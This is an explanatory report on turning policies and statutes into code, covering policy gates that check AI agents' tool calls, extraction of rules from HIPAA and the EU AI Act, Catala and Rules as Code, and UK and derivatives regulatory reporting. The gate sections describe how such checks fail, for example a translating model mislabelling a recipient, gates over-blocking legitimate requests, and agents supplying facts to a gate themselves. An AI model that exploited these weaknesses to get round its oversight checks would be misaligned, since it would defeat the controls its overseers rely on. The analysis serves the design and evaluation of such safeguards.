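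Zwerdling and colleagues' system, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses a similar loop. A model writes guard code for each of an airline's tools, along with examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that break it. The system turns the examples into tests and rewrites the code until it passes them. Its developers then scored the code with 61 tests written by hand, which are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's reading of the policy.

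VeriGuard replaces the tests with a proof. According to Yu and colleagues, its language model writes policy code and a contract, a precise statement of what the code must guarantee, and a program tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the program returns a case where the code goes wrong, and the model tries again. Even proven code can make the wrong decision at run time, because another language model converts the agent's data into the inputs the code expects and could, for example, report an external recipient as internal.

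Instead of translating the policy, a firm can have a second model read it and the conversation before each important call. Yu and colleagues built a version of this called PolicyGuard. With it, agents completed about as many airline tasks as with the compiled gate, but each session took 74% longer on average. When a smaller model did the checking, success across repeated attempts fell well below the gate's. Such a checker can apply vague clauses that no compiler could encode, but it gives the firm no fixed rule to inspect before something goes wrong.

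### When a high block rate is a bad sign

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock, of the security company Sondera, translate policies into Cedar with a generator and two critics. The generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, writes the rules. The "hard critic" is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, references to data that doesn't exist, contradictions, and rules that can never apply. The "soft critic" is another language model, which judges whether the code matches the meaning of the text. The generator revises its rules in response to both.

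Mondl and colleagues tested their method on the 88-rule medical policy that Hong and colleagues had assembled, replaying recorded agent sessions through the Cedar rules. The new rules blocked 55.7% of the ordinary sessions that had passed Hong and colleagues' own checks. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, which is probably true because Hong and colleagues had built checks for only 23 of the 88 rules.

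However, the block rate cannot show whether the refusals were correct, because it counts a session as blocked if the gate would have refused any call in it, whatever the reason.

Many sessions in the detailed results only looked up information. Among ordinary sessions in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record, the rules blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on which tools the agent had. They blocked 100% of sessions in which users tried to manipulate the agent. The block rate therefore hardly distinguishes a routine request from an attack when the task involves a write.

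Some of these refusals may have been right. The policy requires the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before any write, and the recorded agents seldom did both. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, cover this requirement and check the same fact, so they count one problem twice. In live use, the agent might have asked the doctor to confirm after a refusal and then finished the job. A replay cannot show whether it would have, and the experiment did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

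The block rate also includes refusals from rules that were not translated from the written policy. Because the policy lacked some restrictions, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy them from the code of Hong and colleagues' medical-records server. These rules account for about a third of all refusals in the published counts. They may be sensible, but the refusals they produce are weak evidence of how well a model translates prose.

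The Cedar code also shows how a vague clause can become a rule that misses its purpose. The policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs, which is close to the minimum-necessary standard. The Cedar version forbids any query for more than 50 results, a number described in a code comment as a heuristic. This limit would block a doctor's request for two months of daily blood-pressure readings but allow an agent to fetch 50 results unrelated to its task. Another clause limits access to patient care, and its Cedar rule checks that the request's purpose field, which the agent fills in itself, contains the words "patient care".

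### Tests on actual law

Statutes are harder to translate than any of these policies. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract rules from parts of the HIPAA Privacy Rule and from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk AI systems. They also included a voluntary US framework and a Microsoft standard. They then compared the model's rules with those that human annotators extracted from the same documents.

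The system produced 77 separate rules from the Privacy Rule. It often failed at even the simplest task, noticing that a passage contains a duty. It found at least one rule in 76% of the Privacy Rule passages where the annotators had found any, and in 55% of such passages in the AI Act.

The content of the rules differed more. The researchers scored how closely each part of a rule, such as who it binds, what it requires and when it applies, matched the human version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.26 for the Privacy Rule and 0.24 for the AI Act. A rule can score low without being wrong, because two people can describe the same condition in different words. The annotators agreed only moderately on some parts, such as who a rule applies to, much as human coders do elsewhere. Still, these scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes a close match with strong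 human baselines.

The system had the most trouble with features common in legislation. It dropped or softened qualifiers, lost track of scope when the relevant words were in another section, and mishandled nested exceptions. It could also confuse "may", "should" and "shall". Any of these errors can reverse a result under the Privacy Rule. For example, an encoding that loses the word "treatment" from an exception to the minimum-necessary standard would let an agent release whole records for any purpose.

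Even removing duplicates required legal judgement. Article 10 of the AI Act lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The system extracted two duties from this article, one to verify and document that other data would not be enough and one to record why the sensitive data were necessary. It then merged them into one rule, which Datla and colleagues give as an example of successful clean-up. A lawyer might object to the merger, because a provider could record its reasons without investigating the alternatives, as the first duty requires.

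Datla and colleagues call their rules executable, but the rules need much more work before a gate can run them. Each is a form with fixed fields, and the fields for conditions, exceptions and requirements contain ordinary sentences. Somebody still has to turn "unless the patient has authorised the disclosure" into a lookup in the hospital's records. The system labelled 86% of the Privacy Rule's requirements as testable, far more than the 20% of clauses that Garg and colleagues thought a program could settle completely. But a requirement counts as testable if any suitable evidence, including a signed statement, could show compliance. Such evidence is useful to an auditor but may not exist when an agent makes a call.

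In one small trial, researchers gave an AI assistant three checks based on the Privacy Rule, covering permitted uses of patient information, genetic information in insurance decisions, and paid marketing. The share of answers that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%. The checks covered only three of 77 rules and examined the assistant's written answers, not its tool calls. Another language model judged the violations. The trial shows that a rule derived from the law can be useful to an AI system, but it didn't test whether a model can encode the Privacy Rule for a gate.

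Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center have run similar experiments on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the US food-assistance and public health-insurance programmes. Datla and colleagues cite that work for the view that people must still oversee rule extraction when the stakes are high.

The clearest advantage of using a model is that it saves time and money. Processing the Privacy Rule cost about $4 and took an hour or less, while the researchers estimate that experienced annotators would need six to ten hours to write the same number of rules. A hospital could therefore use a model to write a first draft. The draft would omit some duties, and a reviewer who started from the code would find wrong rules but not missing ones. The reviewer would need to start from the regulation instead and look for each duty in the code.

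### What a formal proof establishes

Several of these systems are advertised as using formal verification, but this guarantees only the specific properties that the software proved, which may not include legal compliance.

The simplest proofs concern consistency. Cedar's analysis tools can show that a set of rules contains no contradiction, or that a rule can apply to at least one possible request. These checks catch real mistakes, but a rule can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it sets a limit of $5,000 where the policy sets $500.

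A proof against a contract establishes more. Suppose that a company allows refunds of $500 or less. An engineer could state the requirement in two ways:

```
Contract A:  allowed IMPLIES amount <= 500
Contract B:  allowed IF AND ONLY IF amount <= 500
```

Contract A requires only that the gate refuse every refund above $500. Code that refuses all refunds satisfies it, and so does the code in AWS's documentation that wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. Contract B also requires the gate to allow every refund up to and including $500, so an attempt to prove that the AWS code satisfies it would fail and reveal the error. A proof therefore protects against over-blocking only if the contract specifies which refunds must be allowed.

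Neither contract helps if the policy meant $500 per customer per day. The proof would still succeed, because it compares the code only with the contract, not the policy. Checking the contract against a statute in the same way would require a formal version of the statute, and writing that version is the original problem.

The airline policy contains a good example. Before any change to a booking, the agent must list the details and obtain the customer's explicit confirmation. Suppose a customer says "yes" once and the agent then makes two changes. Three systems applied this requirement to the same airline tests, and each read it differently:

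| System | What one "yes" covers | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | One attempt at one change | Refused |
| The model that reviewed NOMOS's refusals | Every change the agent had announced | Allowed if announced |
| Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog rules | Any later change, even to another reservation | Allowed |

All three readings can be written as consistent rules, and a program could prove that code implements any one of them, but the airline has to decide which one it meant. The choice affects customers. In one NOMOS session, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the retry because the customer's "yes" had already been used, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Under the Datalog rules, an agent could change a second reservation when the customer had agreed to change only one.

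A proof also assumes that the facts supplied to the rules are correct. Many of Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules depend on yes-or-no facts that separate software works out from the conversation. For example, an agent may mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for urgency, which the software checks by searching for words such as "rush" and "asap". If a doctor expresses urgency in words that aren't on the list, the gate refuses the order. Cedar's analysis would not detect this error, because it covers the rule and not the word search. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the recorded facts being accurate.

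Formal tools can still help the person who has to decide what the policy means. Few compliance officers can read Datalog, but most can say whether a particular customer should have received a refund. Palumbo and colleagues' analysis can describe when a rule would block an action, and an engineer can turn those conditions into concrete cases for the officer to judge. A firm could also encode the same policy with two different systems, run both versions on recorded calls, and show the officer only the calls where the results differ. For the airline, this would have exposed the basic-economy error that NOMOS shared with its hand-written test, because Palumbo and colleagues' rules correctly allow the cabin upgrade. The comparison would not expose a misreading that both versions shared.

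## What have governments learned from writing legislation as code?

Governments were turning statutes into programs long before language models could help, because computers calculate most taxes and benefits. This has worked best for laws that consist of arithmetic and conditions about dates, ages and income.

### From one Act to Rules as Code

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. Its first clause makes a person born in the UK a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. The program broke such conditions into simpler ones until it reached facts it could prompt the user for.

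Some of those facts were vague, such as whether someone was of good character. The program treated each vague condition as met and included it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." An official could then judge Peter's character separately.

The team had to rewrite rules that had seemed finished when it reached later sections of the Act. The first version concluded only that a person was a citizen, but another subsection depends on which provision made the person a citizen, so the team added the provision and the date to each conclusion. Another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so the program had to record who was a parent and from what date.

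Sergot and colleagues did not intend to build a working system, and they tried the program on only a limited number of cases. In January 1984 they showed it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and the discussion turned to using this kind of program to test a law while it was still being written.

That idea returned in 2018 with New Zealand's Better Rules programme, whose team coined the term "Rules as Code". Mohun and Roberts (2020) explain in *Cracking the Code*, a report for the OECD, that when a legislature passes a law in ordinary language, every agency, bank and software firm that needs it in a program makes its own translation. Under Rules as Code, the government would instead publish an official version for computers alongside the text, and start work on it while drafting the law.

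An Australian election shows what can happen when a law has no official version in code. According to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italy's electoral law, the New South Wales law on counting votes didn't make clear which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification contradicted itself on this point, and the certified software used the faulty reading, which changed the outcome of a council election. Official code would have given everyone the same reading, but that reading could still have been wrong.

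In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that used Rules as Code on a large scale. Questions about its legal status and how to find and correct errors in it were still open. There has been some progress since. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020 and that the state's consumer regulator built a compliance tool on it. GovCMS, which runs websites for Australian government agencies, has completed a pilot and is moving the work to a production platform. Denmark took a different approach and has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018.

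### A general rule and its exception in Catala

The best-documented attempt to encode statutes is Catala, a programming language that computer scientists at the French research institute Inria designed with lawyers. Statutes tend to state the general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes several pages on, whereas programmers usually test for special cases first. Catala keeps the statute's order, so each paragraph of law can appear directly above its code.

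The example in *Catala* is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. The general limit on the exemption is $250,000. For a married couple filing jointly it rises to $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years. With simpler names than in the original, the code looks like this:

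```
scope JointReturn:
  definition limit equals $250,000

  rule higher_limit_applies under condition
    (spouse1.owned_two_years or spouse2.owned_two_years)
    and (spouse1.lived_two_years and spouse2.lived_two_years)
    and not (spouse1.recent_sale or spouse2.recent_sale)
  consequence fulfilled

  exception definition limit
    under condition higher_limit_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
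```

Suppose that Ann has owned and lived in a house for six years, and her husband Ben has lived there for three. They sell it at a profit of $400,000. All the conditions hold, so they owe no tax on the profit. If Ben had moved in only a year before the sale, the limit would be $250,000 and they would owe tax on the other $150,000. (The statute reaches this second figure by adding up the limits that Ann and Ben would have had if they were unmarried, which takes extra code.)

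The word "exception" gives priority to the higher limit. Without it, both limits would apply to Ann and Ben, and the program would stop with an error rather than choose between them. This error would mean that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself.

Catala also makes programmers settle details that a reader might pass over. It has no built-in year, because the length of a year varies and laws count it differently. For section 121, a tax regulation defines a year as 365 days, so the full program requires 730 days of ownership. The program also stores the periods of ownership and residence separately, because the two do not have to overlap.

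### A lawyer and a programmer at one screen

In French agencies, lawyers in one department usually write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers in another write code from it, often without looking at the statute again. Catala's designers propose that a programmer write the code while a lawyer follows along and checks each interpretation. They don't expect lawyers to write Catala alone.

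The team encoded the central part of section 121, about 15% of its text, in four two-hour sessions with US tax lawyers. At that pace the whole section would take about 53 hours, although the team expected the remaining paragraphs to be easier. The team estimated from this that a small group could encode the entire US tax code within a few years. Eight hours on one section is little evidence for that estimate, even though one of the lawyers considered the section among the hardest in the code.

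The tools took more effort than the example. The team spent about five person-months on the compiler, which turns Catala into other programming languages, and another person-month proving that the compiler's most delicate step preserves the code's meaning. Like the proofs for policy code, this proof does not cover the translation of legal text into code.

Since then, developers have used Catala for much larger laws. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a tool for testing Catala programs, gives the size of several:

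| Law | Lines, including the legal text |
|---|---|
| US home-sale exemption, central part | About 350 |
| French minimum wage | 368 |
| French family quotient, part of the income tax calculation | 776 |
| French family benefits | About 1,500 |
| French housing benefits | 19,655 |

The figures for the home-sale exemption and family benefits come from *Catala*. Housing benefits needed 13 times as many lines as family benefits, so one successful example is a poor guide to how much work the next will take.

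### How the errors came to light

French family benefits depend on the number and age of a household's children, its income, where it lives and who has custody. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The Catala team encoded these rules, then ran test cases through both its program and the government's online simulator, and the results matched.

The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code and found an error that the tests had missed. The simulator applied an income cap on the benefit to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although the cap does not apply to them. The developers corrected the code when the team told them.

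That code belonged to OpenFisca, an open-source engine for calculating taxes and benefits. Its contributors write formulas in Python, a general-purpose language that far more programmers know than Catala, and usually link to the law instead of reproducing it. Their file for family benefits had 365 lines, far fewer than the Catala version, but the comparison is unfair because the Catala file includes the statute. A single error is also not evidence that OpenFisca's programs are less accurate in general. The team found it because two groups had independently encoded the same law and somebody compared the results closely. The error was in a simulator, so it could have misled families about their benefits, but it is not evidence that the state paid anyone the wrong amount.

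Reading the code is not a reliable check either. The Catala team gave 18 French law students with no programming experience a short introduction to section 121 and its encoding, in which the team had reversed a comparison by swapping "at most" and "at least". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Only two of the seven had spotted the error, so the other five were ready to certify a wrong rule with the statute in front of them. The team calls the result encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students did not know US tax law.

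Test cases from officials are a useful second check. France's income tax program dates from 1990 and has about 80,000 lines in a language the tax administration invented. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes Mlang, a replacement for the software that runs this code. The researchers checked Mlang against the administration's private tests, and the administration then began moving its production system to it. The tests made it possible to replace the software without encoding the whole tax law again, but they would not have caught any legal error they shared with the old program.

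According to *Catala*, budget limits at French agencies reduce the number and quality of the test cases that lawyers write. CUTECat generates test cases automatically. It runs the program on one household, records which conditions decided the result, and calculates what would have to change for the program to take a different path. This can produce a household that falls under a rare exception nobody thought to test, but a lawyer still has to work out what that household should receive.

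Other choices are harder to find because nobody outside the agency can see the code. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines how French housing benefits are calculated. The researchers had no access to Cristal, the official program, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. They identified three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

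### Trials and working services

Catala is still mostly in trials. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) listed two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. The documentation in OCaml's *package catala* describes the language as a research project with an unstable compiler that lacks some features. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that the tax administration has used Catala to encode parts of tax law, but this could have been part of a trial and does not mean that the code calculates anybody's tax bill.

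Simpler tools have reached the public. Publicodes is a language developed in France for writing rules in a form that specialists can read. Services built with it run several million simulations a month. They include a government site for businesses, a labour-law site that calculates notice periods for retirement, and a popular carbon-footprint calculator, so only some of the simulations apply legal rules. These services advise people, and an official or employer still makes the decision.

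Disputes within government can also affect a working tool. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes Mes Aides, a French website launched in 2014 that estimated people's entitlement to benefits. In 2020, after disputes over authority, it became part of a broader platform.

It is hard to say how often such projects succeed. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that much of the work appears only on project pages and in conference presentations, where failed pilots are easy to leave out. The most useful figure would be the share of wrong decisions before and after an agency adopted the new code, but neither the French proofs of concept nor the Australian projects have reported this.

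The projects also mostly avoided the problem of discretion. *Catala* covers only laws that leave little room for judgement, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits, and Mohun and Roberts propose official code for only some types of rule. Success with these laws is therefore weak evidence that a program could apply a standard such as "reasonable efforts".

### Keeping the code up to date

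Every encoded statute needs maintenance. In the Panthéon-Sorbonne AI Observatory's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, the project's leaders, Huttner, a lawyer, and Merigoux, a computer scientist, say that they change the program when the law changes. That is easier if they can find the lines that encode the changed law. In France's old tax program, according to a 2022 article on *Catala*, only the person who wrote an expression could tell which article of law it was meant to represent.

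When the law is placed beside the code, a programmer can go straight to the code for an amended article, but must still check whether other rules rely on it. In the British Nationality Act program, for example, the section on legitimacy changed the meaning of "parent" in every rule that used the word.

Transitional provisions, which settle how a new law applies to existing cases, are another source of errors. Suppose a law lowers the income limit for a benefit on 1 January but lets current recipients keep the old limit for two years. A program that stores only the new limit will wrongly cut off some of these recipients. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines this error using Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. It also cites a test of nine language models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time a new civil code took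 effect. The models strongly favoured the newer law. An organisation that asks a model to update its rules should therefore check old cases as well as new ones.

People still do much of this maintenance by hand. PolicyEngine, an open-source project that models US taxes over several years, has experts update its rules and compares the results with TAXSIM, an older tax calculator.

### Calculating a benefit and permitting an action

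Several of these practices would work for a gate that checks an agent's tool calls. A hospital can keep the text of its policy beside each rule, as Catala does, and have a privacy officer supply example requests with the correct decision for each. It can also keep dated copies of old rules for the records they still govern. The qualified answers in the British Nationality Act program resemble Garg and colleagues' residual policies, which leave only the unsettled conditions for a person to decide.

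Catala could supply some of the facts a gate needs. The compiled program for family benefits runs in half a millisecond, which is fast enough to check each call. A broker could use Catala to calculate when it may delete a customer's agreement, and a separate Cedar rule could refuse any earlier deletion. The programmer would again have to decide how to count a year. If they reused the 365-day year from section 121, the gate would permit deletion of Claire's agreement on 13 June 2024, two days before the six-year minimum ends.

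Joint drafting carries over only to rules that the organisation writes itself. A legislature that finds an ambiguity while encoding a bill can change the bill. A hospital can do the same with its internal policy, but if the ambiguity is in HIPAA, it has to choose a reading and accept the risk that a regulator will disagree.

Testing is also harder for permissions. Two programs that calculate a benefit to the cent are unlikely to agree by accident, so a match is good evidence that both follow the same rule. A gate usually returns only yes or no, so two different rules will often give the same answer. Tax programmers can compare their results with an official simulator or an older calculator, but a hospital's own policy usually has only one encoding, and the hospital would have to pay for a second.

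A benefits decision can also wait for missing information. A Catala program stops with an error if a required fact is missing, and an official can then ask the claimant for it. A permission gate must handle the agent's call in the meantime, and the agent may try to supply the fact itself.

Finally, an agency can often correct a wrong calculation by paying the difference, although families may suffer badly first, as they did when a faulty French military payroll system paid some of them three cents. A hospital cannot take back a psychiatric record that its gate wrongly released. The tests for a gate should therefore include many requests that it must refuse, as well as the ordinary cases that make up most of its work.

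## What have firms learned from automating compliance checks?

Banks have had to turn rules into code for years, because regulators require them to report regularly on their loans, capital and trades. Regulators publish the reporting instructions as text, and each bank or its software supplier writes its own program to follow them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, receives about 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its *Digital regulatory reporting*. Consultancies estimate that this reporting costs UK firms £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year.

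Many firms have to follow the same reporting instructions, so they can share one encoding of those instructions or compare several. A hospital with its own policy usually can't do either.

### Two rules and some test data

In June 2018, the FCA and the Bank of England began a six-month pilot with six banks. They wanted to find out whether a regulator could publish its reporting instructions as code that would run directly on a bank's data. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes the two rules they encoded. One requires a bank to hold high-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. The other limits large mortgages: no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. In simplified form, the mortgage rule is:

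```
large_loans = COUNT mortgages WHERE loan > 4.5 × declared_income
compliant   = large_loans <= 15% × COUNT mortgages
```

Suppose a lender sells 1,000 mortgages in a quarter and 140 of them exceed the income limit. At 14%, the lender passes. But the formula doesn't specify whether a remortgage counts as a sale, or which quarter a loan belongs to if the borrower signed in March and received the money in April. Either choice could raise the count from 140 to 160. The engineer has to find the answer elsewhere in the rulebook or make an assumption.

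The pilot team also found that reporting instructions in general, even those that regulators had meant to be unambiguous, often lacked the detail that code needs, so a person had to supply it. The instructions for a single report could also be spread over many legal documents. The team considered five ways of converting them, from writing ordinary code by hand to extracting rules automatically with the language software of the time, and found that none had proved workable on a large scale.

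Subject experts and engineers worked together to write the two rules in JavaScript. The code ran on invented data for simulated banks, so the pilot showed that the method could work technically but not that it would produce correct reports from a real bank's systems.

The team also sorted problems with data definitions into four types:

- The definition covers something that the regulator meant to leave out.
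- It leaves out something that the regulator meant to cover.
- It relies on terms that nobody has defined.
- It is clear, but the firm lacks the information to tell whether its data fit.

Better drafting can fix the first three. The fourth would remain even if the text and the code were both perfect.

### What a bank would save

A second phase ran from February to October 2019, with HSBC joining as the seventh bank. This phase mainly aimed to find out whether the idea was worth paying for. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* presents the pilot team's estimates, which are not an official position of either regulator.

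The team asked large lenders what they spent on mortgage reporting, then estimated what they would spend if the regulator published its rules as code and a central body ran the system that produced the reports. The figures cover staff but not the lender's technology:

| Stage of mortgage reporting | Current annual cost | Estimated cost with shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | £170,000 | £60,000 |
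| Finding and preparing the data | £320,000 | £330,000 |
| Producing the report | £440,000 | £220,000 |
| Sending it | £70,000 | £30,000 |
| Answering queries | £140,000 | £110,000 |
| Lender's share of the central body | None | £361,000 |
| Total, as published | £1,140,000 | £1,118,000 |

Code should help most with interpretation, and the team expected the cost of that stage to fall by about two-thirds. But interpretation accounts for only 15% of what lenders spend. Data preparation costs nearly twice as much and would become slightly more expensive, because somebody would still have to find the figures in old systems and fit them to the new standard.

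The central body would cost about £5.3 million to set up and £3 million a year to run. After paying its share, a large lender would save only 2% a year. The lender would also have to pay to connect its own systems, and after ten years it would still be £457,000 worse off than if it had changed nothing.

The result improved under other assumptions. A lender would recover its investment in the third year if the central body could reuse existing data standards and software. It would do so in the fourth if the new system were introduced alongside a £3 million change to the reporting rules that the lender would have to pay for anyway. Firms save most when rules change, because they avoid interpreting and programming each change separately.

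The team also modelled a system that covered mortgage reports and two other, hypothetical kinds of report. It estimated that a large lender would recover its costs by the seventh year and be £8.65 million ahead after ten. This estimate is weak because the whole projected gain comes from the two hypothetical kinds. The assessment describes their costs and benefits as similar to those of mortgage reports, but its figures give them eventual savings of about £1 million and £1.2 million a year, compared with £99,000 for mortgage reports.

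None of the scenarios includes regulators' costs, and the team estimated the savings at each stage by judgement rather than measurement. The estimates are better evidence of where costs arise than of how much a bank would save. They are a reason for a hospital or bank that wants to encode permissions to budget at least as much for the data behind the rules as for writing them.

Some reports were also hard to encode because banks often adjust accounting totals by hand, and central code could not reproduce those adjustments. In other cases, the rule connecting one accounting term to another was too ambiguous to code. Mortgage data looked more promising. In six weeks, the team built a model with 160 definitions to replace the 860 in ten existing reports, although no firm had used it.

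### Why the UK changed course

The pilots led to a much wider review, in which the Bank of England discussed data collection with more than 130 organisations during 2020. *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector* (Bank of England, 2021) reports that some firms had more than ten internal definitions of a figure as basic as "total lending amount". If a regulator published code to collect each bank's total lending, the code could run without errors at every bank and still collect figures that measured different things.

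Most participants therefore wanted common definitions of data before anything else. They disagreed about what it meant to write instructions as code. Some firms wanted code that would produce reports automatically. Others wanted only instructions as precise as code, which people would then turn into programs. Technical experts tended to favour the second option, because the regulator wouldn't have to maintain versions in several programming languages or tie its rules to one technology.

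Firms said that when they interpreted an instruction themselves, they checked whether the requested data would answer the regulator's question. If they received finished code, they might supply exactly the data it specified without noticing that it was the wrong data. Some Bank staff also worried that firms would stop being responsible for their own data. A hospital that buys ready-made privacy rules for its agents runs a similar risk, because its staff may never check whether the supplier defines "open claim" the same way their own system does.

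The plan that followed in February 2021 put common data standards first and mentioned code only as a possible later step. By 2024, that step had become more distant. The Bank of England and FCA's *Transforming Data Collection* lists reporting instructions in code as something the FCA might provide in the long term. Most of the other projects concern clearer definitions, better templates and fewer redundant reports.

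Parts of this work then became the Future Banking Data programme, according to the Bank of England's *Transforming data collection*. *DP1/26* (2026), a discussion paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks, describes more than 400 reporting templates accumulated over decades. It proposes deleting some, clarifying instructions and possibly using data dictionaries, which define each item. The regulator prefers gradual changes because reforming everything at once would cost too much upfront and could go wrong.

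The regulators and banks in the UK work found that more of the difficulty came from the data than they had expected, so they moved from encoding the rules to agreeing on what the data mean. Neither pilot used the code for live reporting, so this change is not evidence that the code failed.

### A shared interpretation for derivatives

The approach has gone further in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Four firms in the second UK pilot spent an average of £7.1 million a year on derivatives reporting, about six times the figure for mortgages. The UK firms surveyed reported to an average of seven jurisdictions, so they had more to gain from reusable code.

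They also had a better starting point because the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry body, was already developing the Common Domain Model, a standard way to describe trades and the events that affect them. The UK pilot team used the model to encode four data items from two derivatives reports and connected them to test files from banks.

ISDA then built its own Digital Regulatory Reporting system on this model. It launched the first version in November 2022, shortly before new US reporting rules took effect on 5 December (ISDA, 2022). ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023, since updated) lists later versions for Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and the UK. With the US version, the system covers eight of the 14 sets of rules that ISDA plans to include. The remaining six include Switzerland's reporting rules and further EU and UK rules on securities.

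An industry committee reviews each set of rules and agrees on one interpretation, which developers convert into code. ISDA calls this the "golden-source" interpretation, but its page does not explain how the committee settles disagreements. A firm that disagrees can still use its own interpretation. Firms can run ISDA's code as their main reporting system, as JPMorganChase does, or keep their existing program and use ISDA's code to check it. Where the two programs differ, the firm knows which instruction to examine but still has to work out which interpretation is right.

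The committee's agreement does not bind a regulator, and ISDA claims only that the system reduces the risk of penalties. Some authorities have begun to take part directly. The Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the code for Canada's current technical manual and working with ISDA to encode the next version, aiming to finish before firms start testing in about April 2027. In South Africa, Strate, the only company licensed to collect derivatives reports there, plans to publish the rules as code before reporting begins. ISDA says this will be the first time any rules have appeared in code before their introduction. Firms could then find ambiguities before building anything, much as joint drafting helps find them in a statute.

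The evidence of savings comes mainly from interviews that ISDA and the consultancy Capgemini held with firms that had adopted the system. According to Finadium's *ISDA*, a news report on the study, users cut ongoing costs by up to 50% and found it quicker to add a second country's rules after the first. The 50% figure is the best result rather than a typical one, and the interviews left out firms that considered the system and decided against it. Reusing code between countries is still a plausible source of savings, because many regulators now base their rules on the same international data standards.

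### When both sides use the same code

In some countries, both parties to a derivative must report it, and the regulator can compare the two reports. ISDA lists fewer mismatches as a benefit of shared code. Fewer mismatches save work, but matching reports are weaker evidence of accuracy when both parties use the same program, because it can put the same error in both.

Suppose two banks agree an interest-rate contract on a loan of £10 million that shrinks by £1 million a year. After three years, they must report "the amount of the contract". One bank reads this as the original £10 million and the other as the remaining £7 million. Their reports don't match, so somebody investigates and may ask the regulator which figure it wants. If both banks instead use shared code that reports the original amount, their reports match even if the regulator wanted the remaining amount, so comparing them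 no longer reveals the error.

Shared code has the same weakness as using two copies of one model to approve a payment, because a single error affects every user. It is still usually better than separate code, since an expert committee should make fewer mistakes than dozens of separate teams and one correction can reach every firm. But sharing code makes independent checks of it more valuable. Firms can check it by keeping their own programs and comparing the results, and regulators can check it by reading the code.

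A reviewer also needs to know why the committee chose each reading. In October 2026, ISDA introduced a tool that explains why a field in a report has a particular value. According to Srinivasan (2026), in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*, the tool links coding decisions to the rules and to the industry discussions behind them. An organisation that encodes permissions for agents could keep a simpler record of the reason for each reading and who approved it.

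ISDA is also developing AI agents that would turn rule changes into code, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026). This could shorten the time between a new rule and a working program. The committee would then have to agree on its own reading of the rule and also check the agents' reading against the text.

Shared code gives firms a common answer to an ambiguous instruction, but only the authority that wrote the instruction can remove the ambiguity. Clancy (2025) reports in *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework* that firms were still complaining about duplicate and ambiguous reporting requirements at an event held by the EU's markets regulator in December 2025, three years after ISDA launched its code.

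### Reports that pass every check

Banks' reports already go through automatic checks, but the UK regulators' experience shows that passing them can prove little. Industry committees asked the Bank of England for two tools that firms could use before sending their data. One would check that the figures were consistent, for example that the parts added up to the total, and the other would check that they were plausible.

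The Bank agreed to investigate the first tool. It rejected judging plausibility in advance, because plausibility depends on the economy and movements in the wider market. For example, if a lender's average new mortgage falls by half in one quarter, every total in its report may still add up. The fall could be real, or the lender could have left out its largest loans. The consistency check gives the same result in both cases, so somebody has to look at what other lenders reported to tell them apart.

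The firms ISDA interviewed also reported that the databases that collect derivatives reports accepted a high share of their submissions. Acceptance rates are useful for checking whether reports are complete and in the right format, but much less useful for checking whether they are true, because a database can accept a wrong price in the right format.

The mortgage rule from the first pilot has the same limitation because it uses the income borrowers declare. If brokers encourage borrowers to exaggerate their income, more loans fall within 4.5 times the declared figure, and the lender's result improves as its lending becomes riskier. The code would still apply the rule correctly to every record, so somebody would have to compare a sample of declared incomes with payslips or tax records to discover the problem.

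The same approach suits a gate because its log can show only that the agent's calls satisfied the encoded rules. A reviewer can check a small sample of permitted calls to see whether the task required the agent to read or change what it did.

### Security rules for cloud systems

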